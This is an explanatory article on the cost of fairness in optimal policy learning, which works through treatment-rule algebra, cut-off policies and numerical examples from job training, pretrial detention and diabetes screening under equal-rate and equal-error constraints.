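# The cost of fairness in optimal policy learning

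## What is policy learning, and what does "the cost of fairness" mean?

Policy learning means using data about past decisions and their results to choose a rule for future ones. The rule, or *policy*, takes a person's recorded characteristics and returns a decision, such as whether to offer them a place on a training course, whether to give them a loan, or which drug to prescribe. The aim is the highest possible average outcome in the population. Econometricians, statisticians and computer scientists study the problem under names such as statistical treatment rules, empirical welfare maximisation and off-policy learning.

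A fairness constraint rules out some policies, usually because their decisions or their benefits differ too much between groups such as women and men. The best policy overall may be one of them. The cost of fairness is how much lower the average outcome is under the best policy that meets the constraint than under the best policy overall.

### Who gets a place in job training

In the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment, a lottery decided which applicants could receive 18 months of training, job-search assistance and other services. Researchers followed applicants' earnings for 30 months. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, used the study's records of 11,204 adults to look for the best eligibility rule based on years of education and earnings in the year before the lottery.

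Write X for the recorded characteristics. Each applicant has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the earnings that would follow with a place, and Y(0), the earnings that would follow without one. A policy π gives each set of characteristics x a probability π(x) of treatment, which in practice is often just 0 or 1. The *treatment effect* for people with characteristics x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

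the average difference that a place makes to people like that. The *policy value*, in the form used by Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, is

V(π) = E[π(X) Y(1) + (1 − π(X)) Y(0)].

In words: for each person, take the outcome that follows from the policy's decision, then average over the whole population. A little rearranging gives

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) τ(X)].

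The first term is the average outcome if nobody gets a place. It is the same for every policy, so only the second term affects how policies rank. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, therefore drop the first term and define V as the gain over treating no one. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of a loss expressed as a percentage of V.

Places on the course also cost money. Kitagawa and Tetenov put the average cost of services at $774 per person assigned, and in a second set of calculations they subtract it from the earnings of everyone the policy treats. Some people who would benefit slightly from the course are then no longer worth treating, because their gain is smaller than the cost.

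The last ingredient is the *policy class* Π, the set of policies from which the learner may choose. With no limits at all, the solution is simple: treat everyone whose τ(x) is positive. Kitagawa and Tetenov call this the first-best rule. Real agencies can rarely use it. Athey and Wager mention budgets, and also police officers and emergency medical staff who need a rule simple enough to apply in the field. So Π might contain only shallow decision trees, or only "quadrant" rules, which set one threshold for education and one for prior earnings. Kitagawa and Tetenov also tried linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the two characteristics with a cut-off, and a much more flexible rule that treats anyone with a positive estimated effect. Their estimates, in dollars of 30-month earnings per member of the population and relative to treating no one, were these:

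| Rule | Share treated, cost ignored | Gain, cost ignored | Share treated, $774 cost | Gain, $774 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
| Best quadrant rule | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Best linear rule | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Flexible rule | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

The gains are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the linear rule's gain, net of cost, runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532. Some of the flexible rule's lead is probably noise too, since it was fitted and scored on the same people. Still, we would expect the flexible rule to lead, because a richer class of rules allows a higher value.

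The meaning of a "cost of fairness" depends on what the analyst chooses Y to measure. In one lending example from Frauen and colleagues, Y is the lender's profit, so the cost is money the lender gives up and doesn't measure how the borrowers fare. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that Y can also be a concave function of a person's wealth, so that an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to someone poor. The objective then includes some concern for equality before anyone adds a constraint, and the "unrestricted" optimum already reflects it.

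### Choosing a treatment is not predicting an outcome

Accurate earnings forecasts can identify the applicants who will earn little, but they alone can't show which applicants the course would help, because some people may earn little whether or not they take the course.

A deeper difficulty is that no data set contains the right answer for a job-training applicant, whereas a spam filter learns from messages already labeled with the right answer. The records show only Y(1) for a person who got a place and only Y(0) for a person who didn't. Frauen and colleagues call this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Average outcomes can still be estimated. If a lottery decided who got a place, the outcomes of the people without one show what would have happened, on average, to the people with one if they had missed out. Without a lottery, estimating this requires assumptions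 about how past decisions were made.

This difference matters in the job-training data. A linear regression of earnings predicts a positive effect for every applicant. When places are free, the rule based on it therefore treats everyone and gains $1,157, while the linear rule that Kitagawa and Tetenov chose directly for its value gains $1,408. The regression favours applicants with higher prior earnings, whereas the value-maximising rule favours those with lower prior earnings. If the true relationship isn't linear, the regression can fail to produce the best linear rule however large the sample.

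Mistakes also have sizes here. In classification, the usual accuracy score counts every error the same. In policy learning, a wrong decision about a person with characteristics x loses |τ(x)|, the size of the effect. Writing π_opt for the first-best rule, the definitions above give

V(π_opt) − V(π) = E[ |τ(X)| × |π_opt(X) − π(X)| ].

The loss depends on how far the policy departs from the first-best decision for each person in the population, weighted by how much treatment matters to people like them. A fairness constraint may therefore change many decisions and lose almost nothing if the treatment effect is close to zero for the people whose decisions change, or change few decisions and lose a lot if the effect is large for them.

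### Adding the constraint

Let D(π) be some measure of the disparity that a policy produces, and let ε be the *tolerance*, the largest disparity allowed. The fair policy learning problem is then

maximise V(π) over all π in Π with D(π) ≤ ε.

At ε = 0 the constraint demands exact equality. As ε grows it loosens, until at some point it excludes nothing that matters. Nearly all the disagreement in the field is over D, and the main proposals fall into five families:

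- Equal treatment rates require each group to receive the treatment at the same rate; Frauen and colleagues add that the policy may not use the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, and call the combination action fairness.
- Equal error rates require wrong decisions to be equally common in each group, for instance that people who would benefit from a place miss out on one equally often.
- Value fairness looks past the decisions to the average outcome each group gets from the policy, and limits the gap between those averages.
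- Similar treatment of similar people drops groups altogether and requires that two people with nearly the same characteristics have nearly the same probability of treatment.
- Causal definitions ask how the sensitive attribute came to influence the decision, and forbid some routes of influence but not others.

The first four need only the distribution of characteristics, decisions and (estimated) outcomes. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the causal family also requires a model of how the sensitive attribute shapes the other characteristics, and avoids that family because the assumptions are strong. Max-min fairness, a popular variant of value fairness, departs from the template above by replacing the objective instead of limiting the gap. The learner maximises the value of whichever group does worst.

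### The cost, and why it can't be negative

From here on, let π_opt be the unrestricted optimum, the best policy in Π with no fairness constraint, and let π_fair be the fair optimum, the best policy in Π that satisfies the constraint. The cost of fairness is

Cost = V(π_opt) − V(π_fair).

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, use this definition for a learner that makes decisions one after another while it gathers data. The proof that the cost is never below zero takes two lines:

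1. The constraint only removes policies from Π, so π_fair is itself a member of Π.
2. No member of Π has a higher value than π_opt, so V(π_fair) ≤ V(π_opt).

By the same reasoning, loosening the constraint never raises the cost, because every policy that was allowed before is still allowed.

Bearth and colleagues describe an employment office that must send each unemployed person to either vocational training or a computer course, where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from the computer course. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the clients are women. Compared with the computer course, vocational training raises women's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points and lowers men's by 6 points. The unrestricted optimum sends all women to vocational training and all men to the computer course. Compared with sending everyone to the computer course, this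 raises the average chance of finding work by 5 points, because half of the clients gain 10 points.

Equal treatment rates require the office to send the same share p of each group to vocational training, so the value is half of 10p minus half of 6p, which is 2p. The best choice is p = 1, which sends everyone to vocational training. The value is then 2 points, and the cost of fairness is 3 points. If the two rates may differ by ε, the office can send all the women and a share 1 − ε of the men, which lowers the cost to 3(1 − ε), or 2.4 points for a gap of 20 percentage points. The example also shows that a fairness constraint may do little to determine who bears its cost. Under equal rates, the women keep their full gain and the men lose 6 points each.

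The proof needs both policies to be true optima of the same class, and comparisons in practice can easily break either condition.

The measured cost of fairness depends partly on the classes of rules being compared. If someone compares a fair decision tree with an unrestricted neural network, part of the gap comes from using a tree. In the job-training table, moving from the flexible rule to the best linear rule lowers the estimated gain by $459 when places are free, even with no fairness constraint. Bearth and colleagues sensibly compare trees with trees, but the match is imperfect. After their fairness adjustment, the single tree becomes a separate tree for each sensitive group when they translate it back to the original characteristics. An ordinary tree with no access to the sensitive attribute could not reproduce that.

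The other condition fails because nobody knows the true optima. Learners have samples, and a policy learned from a sample falls short of the best policy in its class by an amount called *regret*. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, defines regret as the average welfare lost by recommending the estimated policy and not the one that an all-knowing adviser would pick, where the average runs over the samples that might have turned up. For a learned fair policy the two losses add:

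V(π_opt) − V(learned fair policy) = cost of fairness + value lost through learning.

More data can reduce regret but not the cost of fairness. Athey and Wager prove that, under suitable conditions, the regret of their method shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the policy class Π's complexity to the sample size, so four times the data roughly halves the bound. The cost of fairness would remain even if every person's treatment effect were known. Athey and Wager also allow Π to encode fairness requirements, and they measure regret against the best policy in Π. A fair policy with zero regret may therefore still have a large cost of fairness, because the unfair policies that would beat it are excluded from the comparison.

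### Three ways to report the cost

The simplest way to report the cost of fairness is as an absolute difference, in units of the outcome per member of the population, such as dollars of earnings or percentage points of employment. Averaging over the whole population keeps policies comparable even when they treat different numbers of people, which averaging over the treated alone would not.

The other two reports come from research on dividing resources, and confusingly they share a name. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, had problems such as air traffic control in mind, where the schedule with the lowest total cost of delay may be unacceptable because some airlines lose by it. Their price of fairness is the relative loss,

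(best total utility − total utility of the fair allocation) ÷ best total utility,

a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as a percentage. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, in *The efficiency of fair division*, use a ratio instead: the best total utility divided by that of the best fair allocation. It equals 1 when fairness is free and rises from there. A relative loss of p corresponds to a ratio of 1/(1 − p), so conversion is easy once the reader knows which is which. For two people who share a divisible good, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that insisting on at least half for each, by that person's own valuation, has a price of at most about 1.07. In the terms of Bertsimas and colleagues that is a loss of just under 7 percent. Both papers chiefly derive worst cases over many possible problems, whereas a study of policy learning usually wants the cost in one actual population.

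There is a snag in carrying either measure over. In these division problems utility is never negative, and Caragiannis and colleagues fix the scale completely: a person who gets nothing has utility 0, and one who gets the whole good has utility 1. Policy value has no natural zero. It may be total earnings, or the gain over treating no one, or the gain over current practice, and the percentage moves with the choice. Suppose that in the employment-office example half of the clients find work when everyone takes the computer course. The employment rate is then 55 percent under the unrestricted optimum and 52 percent under the fair one, and the same 3-point loss looks like this:

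| What V measures | V, unrestricted optimum | V, fair optimum | Absolute cost | Relative loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 55 | 52 | 3 points | 5.5% | 1.06 |
| Gain over computer courses for all | 5 | 2 | 3 points | 60% | 2.5 |
| Gain over vocational training for all | 3 | 0 | 3 points | 100% | undefined |

All of these rows are correct. The first shows how much the constraint reduces employment, and the second shows how much it reduces the benefit of assigning people by policy. But a reader who sees "5.5 percent" in one study and "60 percent" in another could easily conclude that the cost of fairness was ten times as high in the second.

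The choice of baseline is also open with real data. Suppose training places were free and a fairness constraint reduced the gain from the best linear rule in the job-training study by $100 per person. That loss would be 7 percent of the rule's $1,408 gain over treating no one, but 40 percent of its $251 gain over treating everyone.

Even the absolute figure depends on the choice of measure. *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) uses both the gain over treating no one and the policy advantage, which adds up the effects on the people a policy treats and subtracts the effects on those it leaves out. The policy advantage equals 2E[π(X) τ(X)] − E[τ(X)]. Both measures rank policies the same way, but differences between policies are twice as large under the policy advantage, so the imagined loss of $100 per person would appear as $200.

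## Why does the policy with the highest value usually violate fairness?

The ranking of policies depends only on E[π(X) τ(X)], whichever baseline an analyst picks for reporting. People with characteristics x contribute π(x) τ(x) to this quantity, and with no limits on the policy, the decision about them does not affect the decision about anyone else. The unrestricted optimum is therefore the first-best rule, which treats everyone with a positive effect and nobody with a negative one. If τ(x) is exactly zero, either decision is optimal. The rule in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) treats these people, while the rule that Xue and colleagues use does not.

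Groups play no part in this argument. They matter only when someone counts how many members of each group have a positive effect.

### One cut-off for everyone

Many programmes have fewer places than people who would benefit. If a policy gives a place to someone who would gain 1 and turns away someone who would gain 2, swapping them raises the value without using an extra place. Once no such swap remains, the policy has a cut-off c, where everyone it treats would gain at least c and everyone it turns away would gain at most c. In practice, as *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) explains, the agency can score people by their estimated effect and set the threshold that fills the places. If only people with negative effects are left, the agency should leave the remaining places empty, so c never falls below zero.

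When some people cost more to treat than others, a policy should rank them by benefit per unit of cost. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) proves that the best policy within a budget applies the same cut-off in this ratio to everyone.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study the decision to detain defendants before trial, where detention is the "treatment" and the benefit is the violent crime it prevents. They prove that fixing the number of detentions leads to the same best policy as assigning a suitable cost c to each one. That policy detains defendants whose probability of committing a violent crime is at least c, whatever their race.

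The unrestricted optimum may well use race or sex to estimate a person's effect, but it then compares the estimate with the same number for everybody. The treatment rate of a group g is therefore

P(τ(X) > c | group g),

the share of the group whose effect lies above the cut-off. Two groups have equal rates only if their effect distributions happen to have the same share above c.

### Two groups in a job-training programme

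Take an invented job-training programme with two groups of equal size. Effects are in thousands of dollars of earnings, net of the cost of a place. In group A they are uniform from −1 to 3, meaning that every value in that range is equally common. In group B they are uniform from −3 to 1. With enough places for everyone who benefits, the cut-off is zero and the unrestricted optimum looks like this:

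| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect if all were treated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Share treated | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Average effect among those treated | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Gain per head of the group | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

A group's gain per person is the share treated times the average effect among those treated, so group A gains 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 per person. The policy violates equal treatment rates by 50 percentage points, and nearly all of the benefit goes to group A.

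A shortage of places can make the imbalance starker. If the programme has places for only a quarter of the population, the cut-off rises to 1, so half of group A gets a place and nobody in group B does.

The disparity can remain even when groups have the same average effect. If group B is replaced by a group C whose effects are uniform from 0 to 2, groups A and C both have an average effect of 1, but the optimal policy treats 75% of A and 100% of C. Although a smaller share of A is treated, A gains more per member (1.125 against 1) because some of its members benefit a great deal. If scarcity raises the cut-off to 1.5, the policy instead treats a larger share of A (37.5%) than of C (25%). Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulation of two populations with equal average risk, where the population with more people at the high-risk end has the higher detention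 rate.

Some of the difference in spread may come from the records rather than the people. The effect τ(x) is an average over everyone with the same recorded characteristics, so uninformative records pull the estimates towards the group's mean. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes this point about risk estimates. The members of group C might be as varied as those of group A. If so, a better questionnaire could help the agency identify those whom the course would harm, and the optimal policy would treat fewer members of group C.

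### Group rates are a poor guide to the cut-off

The agency set the same bar, a gain of zero, for everyone in groups A and B, but an outside auditor could wrongly infer that the bars differed. An auditor who saw that 25% of B got places, against 75% of A, might conclude that the bar was higher for B. Another who saw that the people treated in B gained 0.5 on average, against 1.5 in A, might conclude that it was lower for B.

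Economists call this difficulty inframarginality. The cut-off concerns people at the margin, who just get a place or just miss one. A treatment rate, or an average among the treated, depends on the shape of the whole distribution, including people far from the margin.

The problem has long affected research on police searches, where analysts compare how often officers search each group and how often those searches succeed. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) presents two hypothetical settings with the same search and success rates but different underlying distributions. In one, officers can tell the innocent from the guilty more easily in one group. They search fewer of its members and succeed more often, so both comparisons misleadingly suggest discrimination against the other group. The paper's solution is to estimate the search thresholds themselves.

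A medical example shows how much rates can differ between groups under a common cut-off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018), a later and much expanded version of the paper by Corbett-Davies and Goel, estimates diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race. A proposed guideline recommends screening anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, which would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, because high risk is more common among Asian Americans. Cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans would give both groups a screening rate of 75%. But some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be tested although their risk is too low to justify it.

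Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues also prove in general that if the best cut-off on risk lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every combination of smooth risk distributions, no value-maximising policy has equal treatment rates or equal false positive rates across groups. (A false positive here is a person whom the policy treats although they don't have the condition.) "Almost every" is a technical term here. Exact equality is one equation that the distributions must satisfy, and the combinations that satisfy it are as rare as points on a line drawn across a sheet of paper. The theorem therefore depends on requiring exact equality. With a tolerance of five percentage points, many distributions would pass, and we would need data to tell whether a real population does. In the pretrial records from Broward County, Florida, a common cut-off would detain 39% of black defendants and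 18% of white ones, a gap of 21 percentage points.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues conclude that unequal rates reflect the shapes of the distributions more than the quality of the decisions, and they regard a common cut-off as the better standard of equal treatment. This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the estimates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues describe a malicious official who detains anyone with a risk above 30%. For black defendants, the official uses prior arrests to assign risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, who are just as risky overall, the official ignores such information and assigns everyone the average of 20%. No white defendant is detained, although the cut-off is the same for all. Biased outcome data can cause similar harm without malice, for instance if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. Even perfect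 estimates may reflect past discrimination, which some people will see as a reason to want equal rates whatever the cut-off.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't solve the problem

Hiding the sensitive attribute from the policy tends not to make it fair, because other variables, called proxies, carry much of the same information, as Frauen et al. and Bearth et al. warn.

In the employment office example, vocational training raises women's chance of finding work by 10 points and lowers men's by 6, compared with the computer course. Suppose the office deletes sex from its records but keeps past occupation, that 90% of the women and 10% of the men have worked in care, and that occupation predicts the effect of training only through its correlation with sex. The average effect of vocational training is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4 points among former care workers and −4.4 points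 among everyone else. The best policy sends all former care workers to vocational training, which means 90% of the women and 10% of the men. The gap between women's and men's treatment rates shrinks only from 100 points to 80, while the gain over giving everyone the computer course falls from 5 points to 4.2. This is why action fairness requires equal treatment rates as well as a policy that doesn't use the attribute.

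Deleting race from the model can also reverse the gap in screening rates. In the diabetes data, Asian Americans have a higher risk than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. According to Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, a nominal cut-off of 1.5% is then in effect about 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Cut-offs of 2.2% and 1% would equalise the screening rates, which suggests that deleting race would leave Asian Americans with the lower rate despite their higher risk.

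The same paper proves that no policy can reach the highest value without the attribute when the attribute adds enough information about risk. The loss is not always large, and the authors accept that the legal and social benefits of a race-blind rule may sometimes justify it. But removing the attribute avoids a loss only when it changes no decisions for people with a non-zero effect, and in that case it hardly improves fairness.

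One could also delete the proxies, but Corbett-Davies and Goel object that nearly every commonly used variable correlates with group membership to some degree, and that some strong correlates, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Causal definitions of fairness are more selective because they block only certain routes from the attribute to the decision, but they can be far stricter than they look. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that must not let race affect admission through its influence on test scores. They prove that, under one prominent version of this requirement, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability.

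The definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been, had their race been different along the forbidden route. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can equal that maximum only if everyone in it is also at the maximum. If a change of race could have led to any test score at all, the average includes every applicant in the other group, and repeating the step shows that everybody must have the same chance of admission. The result needs that assumption, because if race merely shifted every score by the same fixed amount, the college could satisfy the definition by using cut-offs that differ by that amount.

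### What each changed decision costs

The cut-off form of the optimum leads directly to the formula for lost value given earlier. Here π_opt is again the first-best rule, and π is any other policy. The average outcome without treatment cancels, which leaves

V(π_opt) − V(π) = E[ τ(X) × (π_opt(X) − π(X)) ].

The product inside the brackets is never negative. Where τ(x) is positive, π_opt(x) = 1, so π_opt(x) − π(x) is zero or positive, and where τ(x) is negative, π_opt(x) = 0, so the difference is zero or negative. Taking the absolute value of the product therefore changes nothing and gives the earlier formula, the average of |τ(X)| × |π_opt(X) − π(X)|.

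No gains in this average offset the losses, so any fair policy that changes decisions for people with non-zero effects loses value. Replacing a decision with a coin toss loses half as much as reversing it.

In the job-training example, treating nobody and treating everybody both give groups A and B equal treatment rates, but both lose the optimal policy's entire gain of 0.625 per head. Treating nobody produces no gain. Treating everybody adds the quarter of A with negative effects, who lose 0.5 on average, and the three quarters of B with negative effects, who lose 1.5 on average. These losses come to 0.125 per head of A and 1.125 per head of B, or 0.625 per head overall, which cancels the gain from treating everyone else.

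When places are limited, τ(X) − c replaces τ(X) in the formula, provided that both policies fill the same number of places. Suppose c = 1 and a place moves from someone with an effect of 1.2 to someone with an effect of 0.8. The two terms are 0.2 each, and their sum is 0.4, which is the value lost by the move. A policy that leaves places empty loses a further c for each empty place.

The formula compares π with the best possible policy, which an agency restricted to shallow trees or linear rules usually can't reach. The best policy the agency can use already makes some wrong decisions, and a fairness constraint may happen to correct a few of them. The constraint still can't raise the total value above that policy's, but not every decision it changes necessarily loses value.

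### When the optimum is already fair

Frauen and colleagues note that the unrestricted optimum may be fair in special cases but generally won't be in practice. We can identify the special cases from the cut-off form.

If treatment effects have the same distribution in both groups, the share above any cut-off is also the same. Treatment rates and gains per person are then equal, however many places there are. Average outcomes may still differ, because one group may earn less than the other without treatment. Two different distributions can also have the same share above one particular cut-off by chance. This happens for groups A and C at a cut-off of 1, where half of each group gets a place.

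If many people have an effect of exactly zero, or exactly c when places are limited, the agency can decide their cases so as to even out the rates without losing any value. This can happen when the records sort people into a few coarse categories.

Effects of one sign for everybody also remove the conflict, because the optimum then treats everyone or no one. Xue and colleagues give a formula that shows how the cost grows as this condition fails. The best policy that treats everyone alike falls short of the unrestricted optimum by

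½ ( E|τ(X)| − |E[τ(X)]| ).

The two terms are equal when all effects share a sign, so the cost is zero. For groups A and B the formula gives ½(1.25 − 0) = 0.625, which matches the calculation above. Equal rates don't guarantee equal benefits even here, since one group may gain more from the same treatment. Max-min fairness is easier to satisfy, and an unlimited policy that may use the sensitive attribute can do so at no cost.

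When treatment benefits everyone, the policy with the highest value treats everyone if there are enough places, but a shortage can make it favor one group. Suppose two groups are the same size, and treatment benefits each person by between 2 and 3 in the first group and between 1 and 2 in the second. If there are places for only half the people, the best policy treats those who benefit by more than 2, so every place goes to the first group.

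## What does it cost to give groups equal treatment rates or equal error rates?

An agency that has to equalise treatment rates can do so in many ways, such as allocating places by lottery or treating everyone. The cost of fairness depends on the best of these policies, so the first step is to find that policy.

### Each group gets its own cut-off

Suppose that the policy may use group membership, and that without a constraint group A has the higher treatment rate. Write r_A(π) and r_B(π) for the two rates, and p_A and p_B for the groups' shares of the population. The agency wants to maximise E[π(X) τ(X)] subject to

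r_A(π) − r_B(π) ≤ δ,

where the tolerance δ is now a gap between two rates. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that charges the policy for every unit of the gap:

L(π) = E[π(X) τ(X)] − λ (r_A(π) − r_B(π) − δ).

Treating one more person moves a small group's rate further than a large group's. In terms of the whole population, r_A(π) is E[π(X) 1_A] / p_A, where 1_A equals 1 for members of A and 0 for everyone else. Collecting the terms that belong to each person shows that treating somebody adds

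- τ(x) − λ/p_A if the person is in group A,
- τ(x) + λ/p_B if the person is in group B.

The policy should treat only people for whom this sum is positive. The fair optimum therefore has a cut-off of λ/p_A in group A and −λ/p_B in group B. Within each group, it still treats the people who gain most.

If the unrestricted optimum already has a gap of δ or less, λ is zero and the optimum stays the same. Otherwise λ rises until the gap is exactly δ. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same structure for binary predictions, where the shift in the cut-off is also inversely proportional to the group's share. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) extends the result to classifiers where one kind of error is weighted more heavily than the other.

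### Equal rates in the job-training programme

In the job-training example, the groups are the same size, so the cut-offs are 2λ for A and −2λ for B. Effects in A are uniform from −1 to 3, so A's treatment rate is (3 − 2λ)/4. Effects in B are uniform from −3 to 1, so B's rate is (1 + 2λ)/4. The rates are equal when λ = 0.5, which makes the cut-offs 1 for A and −1 for B.

| | Unrestricted optimum | Equal treatment rates |
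|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in A, in B | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Share treated in A, in B | 75%, 25% | 50%, 50% |
| Gain per head of A | 1.125 | 1 |
| Gain per head of B | 0.125 | 0 |
| Policy value | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The cost of fairness is 0.125, or $125 per member of the population, which is 20% of the gain over treating no one. As a check, treating a share r of each group gives a value of 2r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when r is one half.

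A quarter of each group gets a different decision. In A, people with effects between 0 and 1 lose a place that would have been worth $500 to them on average. In B, people with effects between −1 and 0 get a place that does $500 of net harm on average. Group B now has twice as many places, but its total gain has fallen to zero because the new participants lose exactly as much as the original ones gain.

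Those new participants may not be worse off, because effects in this example are net of the cost of a place. If a place costs $774, as in the job-training study, someone with a net effect of −$500 still earns $274 more by taking the course, and whoever pays for the course bears the loss. Members of B might then reasonably welcome the constraint. But if the course is free to provide and wastes their time, they bear the loss themselves and have no reason to welcome it.

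### Closing part of the gap

With a tolerance of δ, the same algebra gives λ = 0.5 − δ and cut-offs of 1 − 2δ and −(1 − 2δ). The people whose decisions change have effects between zero and their group's new cut-off, and adding up their losses gives

Cost = (1 − 2δ)² / 8, for δ between 0 and 0.5.

Halving the original gap from 0.5 to 0.25 costs 0.031, a quarter of the cost of closing it completely. The first half costs less because the policy starts by changing decisions for people whose treatment effects are close to zero. Only later does it have to refuse somebody who would gain $900 or treat somebody who would lose as much. Narrowing the gap from 50 percentage points to 40 costs $5 per member of the population, while narrowing it from 10 points to zero costs $45.

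The multiplier λ measures how quickly the cost rises as the tolerance tightens. Differentiating the cost formula shows that a small tightening raises the cost by λ times the change in tolerance. At the unrestricted optimum λ is zero, so the first small reduction in the gap costs almost nothing. With a gap of 25 points left, λ is 0.25, and closing one more percentage point costs about $2.50 per head. Near full equality, a point costs about $5. An agency that can put a dollar value on closing one more point can compare it with the cost implied by λ and stop tightening when the two are equal.

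This pattern of increasing losses extends beyond uniform distributions. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) prove that the loss is a convex function of the fairness required, for a family of measures that includes the gap between treatment rates. This means that each further step towards equality adds at least as much loss as the one before it.

For small changes there is also a rough general formula. Let f_A and f_B be the densities of effects at the unrestricted cut-off, meaning how thickly each group's members cluster around it. Reducing the gap by g then costs about

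g² / [2 (f_A/p_A + f_B/p_B)].

For the job-training programme, the sum in brackets is 1, so the cost is g²/2, and the formula is exact in this case. The cost of equality is low when many people are close to the cut-off.

The group shares also matter. Suppose group B makes up only 10% of the population. Equal rates then require cut-offs of 0.2 in A and −1.8 in B, and the programme treats 70% of each group. The total gain falls by only 0.045, about 4% of the unrestricted value of 1.025, but B's gain falls from 0.125 per head to −0.28, while A's barely moves, from 1.125 to 1.12. Equalising the rates mainly by moving B's cut-off keeps the total loss small because B has so few people.

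### When places are short

If the groups are again equal in size but the programme has places for only 25% of the population, the unrestricted optimum gives every place to group A and has a value of 0.5. Equalising treatment rates requires treating a quarter of each group, with cut-offs of 2 and 0. The value falls to 0.375, a loss of 25%.

The multiplier on the limit on places is 1, equal to the cut-off under the unrestricted optimum. The fairness multiplier is again 0.5, which raises the cut-off by 1 in group A and lowers it by 1 in group B. The absolute cost is 0.125, as it was with unlimited places, and the formula (1 − 2δ)²/8 still holds.

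When places are few, nobody takes a place at a loss any more. Equal rates raise group B's gain from zero to 0.125 per head and lower group A's from 1 to 0.625. The constraint therefore transfers benefit from A to B, though A loses more than B gains, whereas with plenty of places it made both groups worse off by the programme's own accounting. I suspect most people who defend equal treatment rates have the case with few places in mind.

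### Equal error rates

Unlike equal treatment rates, equal error rates depend on whether the decisions are right, and the two depend on different features of the population. If the job-training agency could tell from its records exactly how training would affect each person, the unrestricted optimum would treat everyone who gains and no one who loses. It would make no errors in either group, so requiring equal error rates would not reduce the policy's benefit, despite the 50-point gap in treatment rates.

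Most of the theory deals with decisions that depend on a single yes-or-no outcome, because nobody observes whether a particular trainee gained. In the 2017 pretrial study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the outcome is whether a released defendant commits a violent crime. If p is the probability of that crime and c is the cost of a detention, measured in crimes prevented, detaining the defendant adds p − c to the policy's value.

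Their main theorem assumes that every level of risk between 0 and 1 occurs in the population and that no single level accounts for a positive share of it. Under those conditions, the best policy with equal detention rates uses one risk cut-off for each group, and so does the best policy with equal false positive rates. A false positive is the detention of somebody who would not have committed a violent crime. The two constraints lead to different cut-offs.

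A policy that must detain the same share of each group prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each. As that share grows, the additional people detained are less risky, so the benefit of each further detention falls, and exactly one share is best.

When false positive rates must be equal, the best policy uses a risk cut-off in each group. Suppose that a policy without one detains ten people in some group with a risk of 10% while releasing others in that group with a risk of 40%. On average, nine of the ten detainees would have committed no violent crime. If the policy instead released those ten and detained 15 of the people with a risk of 40%, an average of nine of the 15 would have committed no violent crime, so the false positive rate would stay the same. The policy would prevent six crimes instead of one, but detain five more people. Its value would rise by 5(1 − c),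 which is positive because c is less than 1. A swap like this can improve any policy without a cut-off.

Since the swap doesn't change false positive rates, the result also holds when the rates may differ by some tolerance. It also holds when the number of detentions is fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add a third constraint, equal detention rates among people who have the same value of some "legitimate" factor, such as prior convictions. The cut-off then depends on both the group and that factor. If every variable counts as legitimate, the constraint has no effect.

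The multiplier method gives the form of the cut-off directly. Detaining a person with risk p adds 1 − p expected false positives, so the policy detains when p − c > ℓ(1 − p), which is the same as

p > (c + ℓ) / (1 + ℓ).

Here ℓ is positive for the group whose false positive rate has to fall and negative (but above −1) for the other. The *true* positive rate is the share of would-be offenders whom the policy detains. When this rate must be equal across groups, the charge is proportional to p and the cut-off becomes c/(1 − ℓ). Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues also find that a separate cut-off for each group is optimal under this constraint, which is called equal opportunity.

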